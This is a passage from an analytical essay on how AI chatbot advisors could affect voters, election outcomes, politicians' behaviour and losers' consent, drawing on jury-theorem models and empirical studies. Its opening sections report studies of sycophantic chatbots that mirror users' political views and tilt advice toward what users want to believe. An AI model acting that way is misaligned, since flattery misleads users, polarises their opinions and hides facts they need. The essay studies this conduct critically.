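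A chatbot may echo a user's political views without being pressured to if it already has information about the user. Researchers at Penn State studied 38 people's everyday chatbot use over two weeks and found that models mirrored users' political views more when they could infer those views accurately from the conversation. The memory features that would let an advisor remember a voter's priorities could also make it more partisan.

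### What agreement does to political opinions

The most direct measurements come from Steve Rathje and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In three experiments, 3,285 Americans had short conversations with chatbots about gun control, abortion, immigration, universal health care or, in the control condition, owning dogs and cats (Hedrih 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*). The researchers instructed some chatbots to validate the participant's opinion and others to question it. Agreeable chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and made people more certain of them, while disagreeable ones had the opposite effect.

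The third experiment separated the effect of facts from that of validation by having some chatbots validate or challenge people without giving any facts. The one-sided choice of facts accounted for most of the change in opinions, and validation accounted for people's enjoyment. Removing the validation would therefore make a chatbot less pleasant but not much less polarizing. Participants also considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, so users' impressions are a poor way to check a chatbot for bias.

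These results concern issue polarization. If agreeable chatbots push left-wing and right-wing users outward, the two groups' views move further apart, but voters who become more certain don't necessarily dislike their opponents more. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found a similar pattern in confidence across a set of tasks, one of them about voting. A sycophantic chatbot widened the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions. An ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap somewhat, but the narrowing was statistically significant in only one of two analyses. The effects of ordinary chatbots may therefore vary a good deal with the task and their training.

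Two earlier results seem to conflict with this. Flattery did not measurably reduce learning in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, and BallotBot reduced overconfidence. But both studies used questions about checkable facts, which give a chatbot less room to please a user by choosing what to mention.

### Who would be most affected

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI that knows more than the user and whose objective includes both accuracy and the user's satisfaction. This gives it an incentive to tilt its advice toward what the user would like to believe. A user who understands this can correct for the predictable tilt but still learns less than from a frank advisor, because the advice responds less to the facts. A user who underestimates the tilt mistakes agreement for information, which produces polarization in the model.

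The model predicts that better-informed people get more informative and less slanted advice, so sycophancy would do the most harm to the less-informed voters whom an AI advisor is supposed to help. It also predicts that the distortion matters most when people's wishes and beliefs differ. A sycophantic advisor can talk a voter who likes the president out of a correct suspicion that the economy is doing badly. It can distort less for a voter who already believes that the economy is thriving. The first voter therefore has more to lose in this model, although worries about echo chambers usually concern the second. Egorov and Sonin derive these results mathematically, and experiments have yet to show whether real chatbots and voters behave this way.

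An obvious remedy is to have advisors give the best case against a user's view without being asked. The experiments with opposing chatbots suggest that this would soften opinions and feelings, at least for a while. But participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments consistently preferred agreeable chatbots, which gives companies a reason not to offer anything else. An advisor that challenges users is also vulnerable to political attack. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. A short message saying the chatbot was biased against the participant's party made its corrections 28% less persuasive and led participants to argue back more.

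The corrections kept most of their effect despite that warning, so partisans did not stop listening. An advisor might also draw less suspicion if it gave every user the same arguments on both sides of an issue, as an official voter guide does, and adapted only the explanation to what the user already knew. Auditors could check this by posing as a left-wing voter and a right-wing voter, asking the same question, and comparing the facts each received.

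## What happens when many voters rely on the same advisor

When many voters get their facts from the same advisor, they also share its mistakes. Poorly informed voters can still produce good election results if their mistakes are unrelated, because errors in one direction offset errors in the other. Correlated errors, which voters share because they rely on the same source, don't cancel. Better-informed voters who all consult one chatbot could therefore make worse collective decisions than ignorant voters who guess separately. The risk depends mainly on how many people follow the advice and how reliable the electorate was without it.

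### How separate errors cancel

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet gave this argument its mathematical form in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance, a, of choosing correctly, that a is above one half, and that whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. For an odd number of voters N, the chance that the majority is right is

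P = Σ C(N, h) × aʰ × (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ʰ

where h is the number of voters who are right and C(N, h) is the number of ways to pick h voters out of N. The sum runs from the smallest possible majority, (N + 1)/2, up to N.

If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority is right 57% of the time with three voters, 84% with 101, and more than 99.9% with 1,001. In *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, Estlund (1994) calculates that even if each voter is right only 51% of the time, the majority of 10,000 voters is right 98% of the time.

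Under the theorem, widespread ignorance can do little harm if uninformed voters' errors cancel out. Suppose 900,000 voters know nothing and each toss a coin, while 100,000 know the right answer. The average voter is right 55% of the time. The coin tosses split almost evenly, usually within about a thousand votes of 450,000 each, so the 100,000 informed voters decide the result. If real elections worked like this, informing everyone else would hardly change who won. But Bartels's informed-vote estimates suggest that real voters' errors don't fully cancel.

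### When voters share a mistake

Now suppose that a share s of the voters do whatever one advisor recommends, while the rest vote as before. When the advisor is wrong, the right option's share of the vote is

0.55 × (1 − s)

which falls below half once s passes 1/11, or about 9%.

| Voters who follow the advisor | Vote for the right option when the advisor is right | When the advisor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
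| 0% | 55% | 55% |
| 5% | 57.3% | 52.3% |
| 10% | 59.5% | 49.5% |
| 20% | 64% | 44% |

Once more than 9% of voters follow the advisor, the majority in a large electorate is right exactly when the advisor is. The other voters are still right more often than not, but they no longer determine the outcome. Adding voters doesn't help if the same share of them follow the advisor. Small electorates are vulnerable even below the threshold, because chance affects their results more. If 5% of 1,001 voters follow a mistaken advisor, the majority is wrong about 7% of the time.

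Theorists studied this problem long before chatbots, using an "opinion leader" whom each voter copies with some probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) credits the classical model to Boland, Proschan and Tong in 1989. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) contains an earlier example. If each voter would be right 60% of the time alone but copies an equally accurate leader 20% of the time, the majority is right only 60% of the time, however many people vote.

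A very small dependence between voters is enough to cause this. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that when the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between two people's votes is the square of the chance that each follows the leader. At the 9% threshold, the correlation is about 0.008, which would be very hard to detect by comparing pairs of voters. Yet among a million voters, it gives the right option's vote share a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points from one election to the next, compared with 0.05 points if everyone votes independently.

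In the 1990s Krishna Ladha extended the theorem by limiting the average correlation between pairs of voters instead of assuming a leader. This helps explain why a shared advisor matters more than a persuasive spouse. An electorate of a million contains about 500 billion pairs of voters, and a married couple who always vote alike are only one of them, so even many such couples barely raise the average. A popular chatbot can raise it much more because it links every one of its followers to all the others.

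Closer elections need fewer followers. If the right option would lead by L among independent voters, a mistaken advisor reverses the result once its share of followers passes

L / (1 + L)

A 10-point lead gives the 9% threshold, a 4-point lead gives 3.8%, and a 1-point lead gives 1%. Karge presents this threshold for approval voting, in which people can support several options, but the arithmetic is the same when each person has one vote. With more than two options, L is the lead over the strongest rival. An advisor with very few followers could therefore change which of several nearly tied parties comes first.

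### An advisor that knows more than the voters

Suppose the advisor is right 90% of the time. If everyone follows it, each voter's accuracy rises from 55% to 90%, but the electorate's accuracy falls from near certainty to 90%. If only 10% follow it, the electorate's accuracy still falls to 90%, but the average voter's rises only to 58.5%. In either case, a survey would show that voters were better informed, even though the majority would choose the wrong option more often.

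But no real electorate was ever nearly certain to be right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, votes can be correlated even when people never influence one another. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other in the polling booth, but many may have read the same misleading report. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) therefore proved a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. In their model, whether a very large electorate chooses correctly depends on whether the circumstances its members share, including their evidence, help or mislead them.

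With this more realistic starting point, a shared advisor can improve results. Suppose that shared information is good in 80% of elections, when each voter is right 55% of the time, and misleading in the other 20%, when each is right 45% of the time. Without an advisor, a large electorate is right in 80% of elections. Once more than about 9% of voters follow an advisor that is right 90% of the time, the electorate is also right 90% of the time, because the advice corrects more wrong majorities than it overturns right ones. If the advisor is right 99% of the time, the electorate is wrong in one election out of a hundred.

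The case against a shared advisor therefore depends on whether it errs more often than the parties, newspapers and broadcasters whose mistakes voters already share. I know of no good measure of either error rate.

It also matters whether the advisor's errors always favor the same party. If they favor different parties at different times, voters may be able to correct a bad choice at the next election. They lose that chance if the advisor always recommends the same party and enough people follow it. If each of two parties is the better choice half the time, this advisor is right half the time, but the party it recommends wins every election.

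### Voters who question the advice

Estlund argues that deferring to an opinion leader can sometimes make a group more accurate. In one of his examples, a leader is right 80% of the time, and two voters each agree with the leader 60% of the time and are right 60% of the time. Even so, one voter being right doesn't make the other any more or less likely to be right, so the independence assumption in Condorcet's jury theorem still holds.

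The example works because the two voters disagree unusually often when the leader is right, which offsets their constant agreement when the leader is wrong. Millions of voters can't balance each other this way, because any three people choosing between two options must include two who agree. The example therefore doesn't remove the problem for a large electorate.

Estlund's more practical point is that the way people defer affects how often they are right. He imagines someone who follows the *New York Times*'s editorials on seven questions out of ten. If the newspaper is right 70% of the time and the reader chooses at random when to reject its advice, the reader is right only 58% of the time. A reader who knows which subjects the newspaper tends to get wrong can do better by rejecting its advice on those.

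The same applies to people who consult a chatbot. If a quarter of the advisor's followers catch each mistake and vote the right way, the 9% threshold in the earlier example rises to about 17%. If half do, the right option still gets at least half of the vote, however many followers the advisor has. Links to original documents can therefore help even people who never open them, because other voters' checking protects the result. But noticing a problem may not be enough, since people in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues who noticed the slant seemed to be swayed anyway.

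### Several advisors

Competition between advisors helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose 30% of voters follow advice and are split equally among advisors that are each right 90% of the time, while the other voters are each right 55% of the time. The table shows how often a large electorate chooses the wrong option if the advisors err independently, and if half of each advisor's errors are common to all of them.

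| Number of advisors | Electorate wrong, independent errors | Electorate wrong, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 5.0% |

If three advisors make independent errors, at least two have to be wrong at once to mislead the electorate. But when advisors share errors, adding more of them can't bring the electorate's error rate below 5%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) finds a similar limit for groups of AI agents that vote, because correlated errors keep the majority's error rate above zero even as the group grows.

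It isn't clear which column is closer to reality. ChatGPT and Grok steered the same invented Welsh voter toward different parties, but models from several companies favored the same Japanese party for left-leaning voters. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) cites tests in which leading models of similar accuracy disagreed on 16% to 38% of multiple-choice questions. The models therefore aren't copies of one another, but the tests don't measure how often they would make the same political mistake.

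A voter can also ask several chatbots and go with the majority, although the answers may be confusing. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent advisors are each right 90% of the time, their majority is almost always right, but at least two advisors support each side in about 61% of cases. Disagreement is therefore normal even among good advisors. Agreement is less reassuring when advisors share sources. In the table's example, three independent advisors are all wrong once in a thousand elections, while three that share half their errors are all wrong about once in twenty.

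### Why people would follow a shared advisor anyway

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that an unexpected event will make the algorithm fail for everyone at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even without such an event.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or buy a more accurate ranking made by an algorithm, which is the same for both firms. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both buy the ranking, the second firm to hire has to take the algorithm's second choice. Its own staff would rank the candidates independently and might catch a mistake the algorithm made.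 Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, each firm does better by buying the ranking whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither bought it.

Voters who rely on the same advisor face a similar problem because their errors are no longer independent and so are less likely to cancel out, whereas the firms' problem comes from competing for job candidates. Voters also have even less reason than the firms to avoid the shared tool, since a firm that forms its own opinion may get a better employee, but a voter who does so almost never changes the result. It is therefore sensible for each voter to use the most accurate advisor available, even when many voters doing so makes the electorate less reliable.

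Monoculture doesn't always do serious damage. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the losses in a related hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare there does not seem grave. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a nearly perfect algorithm would also avoid the problem, since both firms would get excellent candidates. But we can't tell from hiring models how much harm monoculture would do in an election, where a small shift in votes can change the outcome.

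### How large a swing could be

The jury model assumes that followers obey the advisor completely, but real users mostly don't. A more realistic estimate multiplies the share of adults who use chatbots for election information, the share of those users who want help choosing, and the share of that group whose votes change in one direction. In Pew's October 2026 survey, the first two figures were 8% and 40%. If one person in 25 in the last group switches, then

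0.08 × 0.40 × 0.04 = 0.00128

so about 0.13% of adults switch. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by about 0.26 percentage points.

| Adults using chatbots for election information | Users wanting help choosing | Net switches in one direction | Adults who switch | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 40% | 1 in 25 | 0.13% | 0.26 points |
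| 50% | 40% | 1 in 25 | 0.8% | 1.6 points |
| 50% | 40% | 1 in 4 | 5% | 10 points |

At today's level of use, an advisor could therefore decide only a very close race, such as Georgia in 2020, which Joe Biden won by 0.24 points. If half of adults used chatbots for election information, the change would be about as large as Donald Trump's 1.5-point margin in the 2024 national popular vote.

Overturning the 10-point lead in the jury example would require 5% of the electorate to switch. At the switching rate in the first two rows, only 1.6% of adults would switch even if all of them used a chatbot. The 9% threshold would matter in practice only if people followed their advisors' recommendations much more often.

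One in 25 is an assumption, somewhat higher than the effects on vote choice in the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, where the chatbots openly argued for a candidate, but lower than those in Canada and Poland. It is also a net figure, so if 7% of people switch one way and 3% the other, the change is 4%.

The calculation assumes that every advisor leans the same way. If 60% of the people seeking help use advisors that favor one party and 40% use advisors that favor the other, four fifths of the effect disappears. The calculation also assumes that chatbot users are as likely to vote as everyone else and that the effect lasts until they vote. The estimates for wider use assume that new users will want help choosing as often as today's users do. That may be wrong, because today's users went looking for election information on their own.

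Effects could also be larger in primaries and on ballot measures than the national averages. Because a popular advisor serves every district at once, a small slant in its advice could tip many close races toward the same party.

### When voters want different things

The jury theorem applies only when there is a correct answer, and elections don't always have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even the question voters face in a presidential election is ambiguous. They might be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences.

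Bad advice can reverse an election much more easily when voters' interests conflict than when they share a goal. Suppose a ballot measure would help renters, who are 40% of voters, and hurt homeowners, who are 60%. If each voter has a 55% chance of voting in their own interest, 49% vote yes. The measure fails, which is the right result for the majority, but only by 2 points. An advisor that wrongly tells everyone to vote yes can then reverse the result if about 2% of voters follow it.

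Tailoring advice to each voter's interests gives some protection against the advisor's errors. If the advisor wrongly thinks the measure would help homeowners and hurt renters, it sends the two groups in opposite directions, so some of its errors cancel. About 9% of voters would have to follow it for the result to be reversed. If it understands the measure but occasionally mistakes a renter for a homeowner or vice versa, its errors mostly cancel, as separate voters' errors do.

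On other questions, such as whether abortion should be legal, people may still disagree after learning every relevant fact. We can't use the theorem to decide which side should win, although we can still ask whether false information changed the result. The theorem also needs a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the discussion or the vote, so it becomes harder to apply if the advisor changes what people value. If a chatbot persuades millions of people to care more about economic growth and less about equality, they may vote differently without making a mistake by their new standards. People could reasonably object to one company having so much influence, even if its chatbot never got a fact wrong.

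## How politicians and parties respond to better-informed voters

Better-informed voters could change how politicians govern even if few voters change their votes. Elections let voters remove officials who perform badly, and they give officials who expect this a reason to perform well. The second effect depends on what officials think voters will notice. A mayor in a close race may turn down a bribe because a scandal could lose them 2% of the vote, in which case there is no scandal and no votes change.

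### Published audits in Brazil

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing how municipalities chosen by lottery had spent federal money. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spent about ten days in each place, and the government then posted a summary online and sent it to the media. Ferraz and Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, compared 205 municipalities audited before the October 2004 elections with 168 audited afterwards. All had first-term mayors, and about 40% of first-term mayors normally won reelection.

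On average, the early audits had no clear effect on reelection. The estimate was a drop of 3.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10. But the average hid large differences between mayors:

| What the auditors found | Change in the mayor's chance of reelection |
|---|---|
| No corruption, in a place with local radio | +17 points |
| Two violations | −7 points |
| Two violations, in a place with one local radio station | −11 points |
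| Three violations | almost −14 points |

Voters seem to have expected some corruption, so they punished mayors who were more corrupt than expected and rewarded those found to be clean. The Metaketa I trials found no such effect, and publicity may explain the difference. In the small city of Viçosa, a challenger showed the audit findings on a large screen downtown and beat the mayor by 200 votes. An AI advisor that answers one voter in private creates no such publicity. It might have more influence by helping journalists and rival candidates find damaging findings in long reports.

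The lottery determined when a town was audited, but not how corrupt its mayor was or whether it had a radio station. Ferraz and Finan found similar results after controlling for differences in education, urbanization and political competition, which makes other explanations less likely. Their study shows how voters reacted, but not whether the threat of an audit made mayors more honest.

### Press coverage in the United States

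Evidence on politicians' own behavior comes from American newspapers. A newspaper writes more about a member of Congress if many of its readers live in that member's district. District boundaries often cut across newspaper markets for reasons unrelated to politics, so some members get much less coverage than others. Snyder and Strömberg (2008), in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, measured the fit between markets and districts on a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with the worst fit, a perfect fit went with these differences:

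- Residents were about 28 percentage points more likely to name a House candidate correctly.
- Representatives testified at congressional hearings 46% more often, frequently to request money for local projects.
- The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' voting records was about 25% smaller.
- Federal spending per person was about 10% higher.

Residents of well-covered districts were no better at naming their senators or saying which party controlled the House. This suggests that they learned from the coverage and were not simply more interested in politics. The spending result is less secure. When Snyder and Strömberg looked only at places where redrawn boundaries had changed the fit, the increase was 3% to 5% and statistically weak. A typical difference in coverage is also only about a quarter of the full range from 0 to 1, which would mean roughly 2% more spending.

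*Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures* (Myers, 2025) applied the same method to American state legislatures from 2000 to 2022. Legislators with more coverage sponsored more bills, missed fewer votes and stayed closer to the center of opinion in their districts. Being moderate also gained candidates more votes where coverage was stronger.

AI advisors could provide some of this scrutiny where newspapers don't, since votes and hearing transcripts are public. But they might not replace newspapers in telling people about representatives they didn't ask about, or in uncovering facts that are in no official record.

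Representatives who work harder for their districts don't always benefit the country. If voters everywhere became better informed, every representative might lobby harder for local projects, and total spending would rise or the efforts would cancel out. Maskin and Tirole, in *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, show in a model that officials seeking reelection can widen the deficit by spending on particular groups to show that they share those groups' concerns. If voters can see the effect on the deficit, officials may become more careful when voters don't know how much they favor spending. An advisor that tells voters about a new bridge should therefore also tell them the total cost of all such projects.

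Both newspaper studies found that coverage helped incumbents, while Bartels estimated that fully informed voters would support them less. Incumbents may have earned the extra support by working harder, or newspapers may have made incumbents' names more familiar. An AI advisor that gave challengers equal space would do less to make incumbents familiar to voters.

### Why seeing effort can reduce it

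More information can also make politicians behave worse. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita (2014), in *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?*, argue that researchers go wrong by asking how informed voters would judge politicians without asking how politicians would adapt. One of their models concerns effort. In a simple version, the quality of a city's services is

result = ability + effort + luck

Suppose a mayor's ability is equally likely to be 4 or 2, and nobody knows which. The mayor's result in office is ability plus 1 for hard work, plus luck, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A challenger has the same odds of high ability, so voters keep the mayor if the result suggests high ability.

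Voters who see only the result, and expect the mayor to work hard, reelect the mayor if the result is at least 4. That is halfway between the 5 they expect from an able mayor and the 3 they expect from a less able one. A mayor who slacks off looks less able and often falls short of 4. Voters who also see the mayor's effort adjust for it, and require only a 3 if the mayor did nothing.

| Chance of reelection | Mayor works hard | Mayor does not |
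|---|---|---|
| Voters see only results | 50% | 26% |
| Voters also see effort | 50% | 50% |

In the second row, the mayor gains nothing by working hard. If voters judge the effort correctly, an able mayor wins 84% of the time and a less able one 16% in both rows, so voters recognize ability equally well in each. When voters can see the effort, they therefore lose the mayor's hard work and get no benefit in return. They would do better to promise in advance to reward effort, but on election day they care about the next term, which past effort can't improve.

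The result depends on the assumption that a mayor's effort now doesn't predict effort later. If hardworking mayors tend to stay hardworking, voters who see effort have good reason to reward it. Members of Congress with more press coverage also worked more, whereas the model would predict the opposite if coverage mainly revealed effort. The model describes a possible danger, but the American evidence suggests that it isn't the usual case.

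Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita's main model concerns policy. The incumbent is either a moderate who does what voters want or an extremist who would prefer something else. If voters see the policy itself, any departure from their wishes exposes an extremist. The extremist therefore either imitates a moderate completely or gives up on reelection. Imitation is worthwhile if

1 − δ < δ × (4 − 3p)

where δ is the weight the extremist puts on the next term, 1 − δ is the weight on this one, and p is the chance that the challenger is a moderate. The left side is the cost of imitating a moderate now. The right side is the expected cost of losing office, which could put an extremist from the other side in power. If p is one half, imitation pays once the next term counts for more than about 29% of the total.

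In a model by Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, voters who only feel a policy's effects can't be sure who chose it, so an extremist politician moves partway toward them to improve the odds of reelection. When voters are informed, extremists moderate either fully or not at all. If they care a lot about reelection, they all choose the policy voters want in the first term, and voters can't tell which incumbents will change course in the second. If they care little, voters can identify them easily, but only after getting an extreme policy. Either outcome can be worse for voters than the partial moderation that ignorance produces. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita stress that they aren't recommending ignorance. In their models, more information never hurts voters if politicians don't adapt to it, but it can help or hurt if they do.

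### Choosing what looks right

Another danger is pandering, where an official does what voters think is right despite knowing better. In Maskin and Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge*, officials know which of two policies is better, but voters don't. Suppose voters are 60% sure that a rent freeze would help tenants. If officials badly want to stay in office and voters won't learn the truth before the election, every official supports the freeze. Officials are then right 60% of the time, no more often than a referendum would be.

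Officials stop pandering if voters are likely enough to find out before the election whether a decision was right. An AI advisor could help by tracking a policy's results. It could also improve voters' opinions about which policy to choose. If voters favor the right policy 90% of the time, an official who panders to them is right 90% of the time. Neither remedy works well for decisions such as pension reform, because the results take decades to appear and few people want to study the details.

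Pandering is hard to identify in practice. Maskin and Tirole cite research showing that American states with elected utility regulators have lower electricity prices for households. Those regulators might be keeping prices low by protecting customers from overcharging or by postponing repairs that voters can't see.

In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) explains why seeing a decision can be worse than seeing only how it turned out. His example can be applied to a finance minister who has to decide whether to prepare for a banking crisis. A crisis comes half the time, and half of ministers are able. Able ministers always recognize a coming crisis, but when none is coming they are right only half the time. Other ministers are right half the time in either case. If all ministers follow their own judgment, they are right 62.5% of the time.

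If able ministers predict a crisis 75% of the time and others 50%, preparing for one makes a minister look able. When voters see the decision, ministers have a reason to prepare every time, whatever they believe. If they all do, they are right only 50% of the time and voters learn nothing about who is able. When voters see only whether the minister was right, a minister's best way to impress them is to make the right decision. Prat shows that the problem arises only when one decision is much better evidence of ability than the other, so seeing decisions is often harmless. *Costly transparency* (2012) adds that when people have strong opinions beforehand about the right decision, it is never best for them to see both an expert's decision and its consequences.

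### Which information helps

The effect of an AI advisor on politicians therefore depends on what it tells voters:

| Information about | What voters gain | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Results | A reason for officials to make decisions that work | Voters reward luck, or results come too late |
| Actions | Evidence of corruption and broken promises | Pandering, conformity, less effort |
| Ability | A better choice of officials | Less need for officials to prove themselves by working |

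Information about results seems the safest, but it is the hardest for a chatbot to provide. Votes and speeches are available as text within hours, while judging a policy's results requires separating its effects from everything else that happened. An advisor that uses whatever is easiest to find will mostly tell voters about politicians' actions. A better one would compare a city's crime or school results with those of similar cities, which removes some of the effect of luck, and say when it is too early to judge.

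Voters still need to know what officials did when the action itself is the offense. A mayor who takes kickbacks isn't using expertise that voters lack, so scrutiny discourages little useful judgment. The case for giving officials some discretion is strongest where they know more than voters and have no personal stake in the decision.

### Whether close scrutiny prevents compromise

Compromise requires legislators to accept things they oppose. A legislator might vote for a fuel tax she promised to oppose because the same deal pays for a hospital in her district. An advisor that searches her record for votes on taxes will report a broken promise, and if she expects this, she may refuse the deal. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita's policy model suggests a similar risk, since an incumbent gains nothing from a partial concession if voters will reject her for any departure from their wishes.

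The philosopher Nguyen makes a broader version of this argument in *Transparency is Surveillance*. Public scrutiny works well if outsiders can recognize good reasoning, but experts often rely on an understanding that outsiders lack. An AI advisor could narrow that gap by explaining why a legislator accepted a deal, but it would make the problem worse if it reduced her record to a percentage of promises kept.

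The evidence is mixed. In the United States, members of Congress voted along party lines less often where press coverage was greater, so scrutiny by local voters did not push them further apart. But in Switzerland, the upper house replaced votes by show of hands with electronic voting in 2014 and began publishing more of its members' individual votes. Benesch, Bütler and Hofer, who reconstructed earlier votes from video recordings, found that members followed their party's line more often after the change. Anyone willing to watch could already see the earlier votes, so making votes easier to look up was enough to change behavior. AI advisors would make many other records easier to look up.

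These findings are compatible if legislators respond to whoever monitors them. Local newspapers inform ordinary voters, while party leaders and interest groups have more reason to search a database of votes. AI tools will serve both audiences, and party leaders and interest groups may well use them more thoroughly.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat found signs that members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee prepared better but also conformed more after learning in 1993 that transcripts of their meetings would become public. They judged that the benefit outweighed the harm. But central bankers don't face voters, so legislators might respond differently.

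Legislatures can limit the damage by keeping negotiations private and publishing the final deal and votes. Many open-government laws already exempt material that predates a decision from disclosure. Voters can still judge the whole deal, but they can't see who weakened it or for whom.

### Platforms written for chatbots

Parties can also respond by changing the information that chatbots find about them. Hall predicts on freesystems that they will publish policy pages in formats that language models can easily process, and will contact AI companies to make sure models describe them accurately. Campaigns adapted to television, search engines and social media in similar ways, and a party that chatbots overlook could become invisible to many voters. Hall writes that some of this is already happening informally but gives no examples, so it is mainly a forecast. The Japanese Communist Party's prominence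 in chatbot advice shows what a party could gain, though its open website may not have been designed for that purpose.

Voters could compare candidates more easily if candidates published their positions in a standard format. But advisors could mislead voters by repeating candidates' claims as facts. Any candidate can easily write "I will make housing affordable." If an advisor matches that sentence to voters who care about housing, every candidate has a reason to publish it, and soon it no longer distinguishes any of them. Candidates with the best web teams could still gain by publishing such promises on more pages and in more places.

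Candidates' claims are harder to fake when AI advisors check them against the candidates' records. A candidate who promises affordable housing but voted against every new development would no longer be matched with voters who want affordable housing, and would have to vote differently to regain the match. Campaigns would then have less reason to spend money on websites and more reason to care about what their candidates do in office. Hall compares this with how journalists have always handled political spin.

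The method has two weaknesses. Challengers often have no voting record, so an advisor must either accept their promises or treat them as unproven, which favors incumbents. Legislators could also start voting to get better assessments from the advisor, for example by supporting popular housing bills that they know will fail. This would work if the advisor counted votes, but less well if it checked whether each bill had any chance of passing and what happened if it did.

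## Trust in elections and acceptance of defeat

Even if voters choose well and officials count every ballot correctly, an election settles who governs only if the losing side accepts the result. AI advisors could affect this acceptance, known as losers' consent, by changing how often each side wins, what people believe about the count, and whether they think the winner's supporters voted freely.

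### Why losers obey

The political scientist Adam Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, explains losers' consent by self-interest alone. He imagines a country that picks its government by tossing a coin. The losing side might gain by fighting for power straight away, but if it has a good enough chance of winning a later toss, it does better to wait. It accepts defeat if

(1 − x) + V > R

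where x is the winner's share of whatever government has to give out this term, 1 − x is the loser's share, V is what the loser expects from all later terms under democracy, and R is what it expects from fighting now. V depends on the loser's chance of winning future elections and on how much winners leave for losers. The winner faces a similar choice, because it has to prefer risking the next election to canceling it.

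Suppose government distributes 100 units each term, of which the winner takes 70 and the loser gets 30. The losing party gives all later terms together four times the weight of this one, and has a chance q of winning each later election. If it accepts defeat, it expects

30 + 4 × (70 × q + 30 × (1 − q)) = 150 + 160 × q

If the party fights, it has an even chance of seizing power and keeping all 100 units in every term, which is worth 500. It loses 60 from the fighting, win or lose. The expected value of fighting, R, is therefore 0.5 × 500 − 60 = 190, and the party accepts defeat if q is above 25%.

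| The losing party's situation | Value of accepting defeat | Better choice (fighting is worth 190) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning later elections | 230 | Accept |
| 40% chance | 214 | Accept |
| 40% chance, but the party believes it is 20% | 182, as the party sees it | Fight |
| 20% chance, but winners take only 60 units | 216 | Accept |

The table suggests two ways AI advisors could strengthen losers' consent. They can correct a false belief that officials rig the count, a belief that would make a party underestimate its chances of winning. They can also make parties more responsive to voters. A losing party that changes an unpopular policy has a better chance next time if voters notice the change, and a government that fears losing votes may leave the other side better off.

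But advisors could also weaken consent by making elections more predictable. Suppose a party would get 48% of the vote from fully informed voters, and that luck and voters' mistakes move its share up or down by about 3 points in each election (one standard deviation). It wins about one election in four, just enough to make waiting worthwhile in the example. If better information cuts these swings to 1 point, the party wins about one election in 44 and would do better to fight. In *Democracy for Realists*, Achen and Bartels count regular turnover among the benefits of elections, even if droughts and badly timed recessions cause much of it. A party can escape permanent defeat by changing its policies, but one that represents a religious or ethnic minority may not be able to change enough.

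The historical record fits the view that losers need a realistic chance of winning later to accept defeat. Przeworski reports that democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two thirds of the seats in the legislature, and that they lasted longest when the head of government changed every two to five years. In *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states*, Przeworski (2014) analyzed about 3,000 elections since 1788. Countries took an average of nine elections to reach their first change of government through an election, 3.4 more to reach the second and 2.3 more to reach the third. Losing becomes less frightening once the other side has also lost and left office. Some of this pattern could reflect differences between countries, since those with secure institutions would have both more changes of government and fewer coups.

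Wealth mattered much more than any of these factors. As of the late 1990s, no democracy had ever fallen in a country with an income per person above that of Argentina in 1976, about $6,000 in 1985 prices. Most people in rich countries have a lot to lose from a fight, so the condition probably holds there by a wide margin, and modest effects of chatbots would not reverse it. The margin is smaller in poorer and newer democracies.

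Przeworski adds that losers can use the vote count to estimate how many people would oppose them if they rebelled, and winners can use it to estimate how much resistance they would meet if they took too much. Votes cast on a chatbot's suggestion might be a worse guide, since people who followed a recommendation without much conviction may not defend the result. But people who vote out of habit may not defend it either, so it isn't clear that advisors would make the count less informative.

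The condition treats each side as a single actor, although a rebellion needs many people to act together. In *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, Fearon (2006) models citizens who can remove a ruler only if enough of them rebel, which is hard to arrange when each person sees only their own treatment by the government. An AI advisor could tell millions of people that their government had broken the election rules. But because it would tell them privately, none could be sure the others knew, so they would still need newspapers and public protests to coordinate.

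### What losing does to trust

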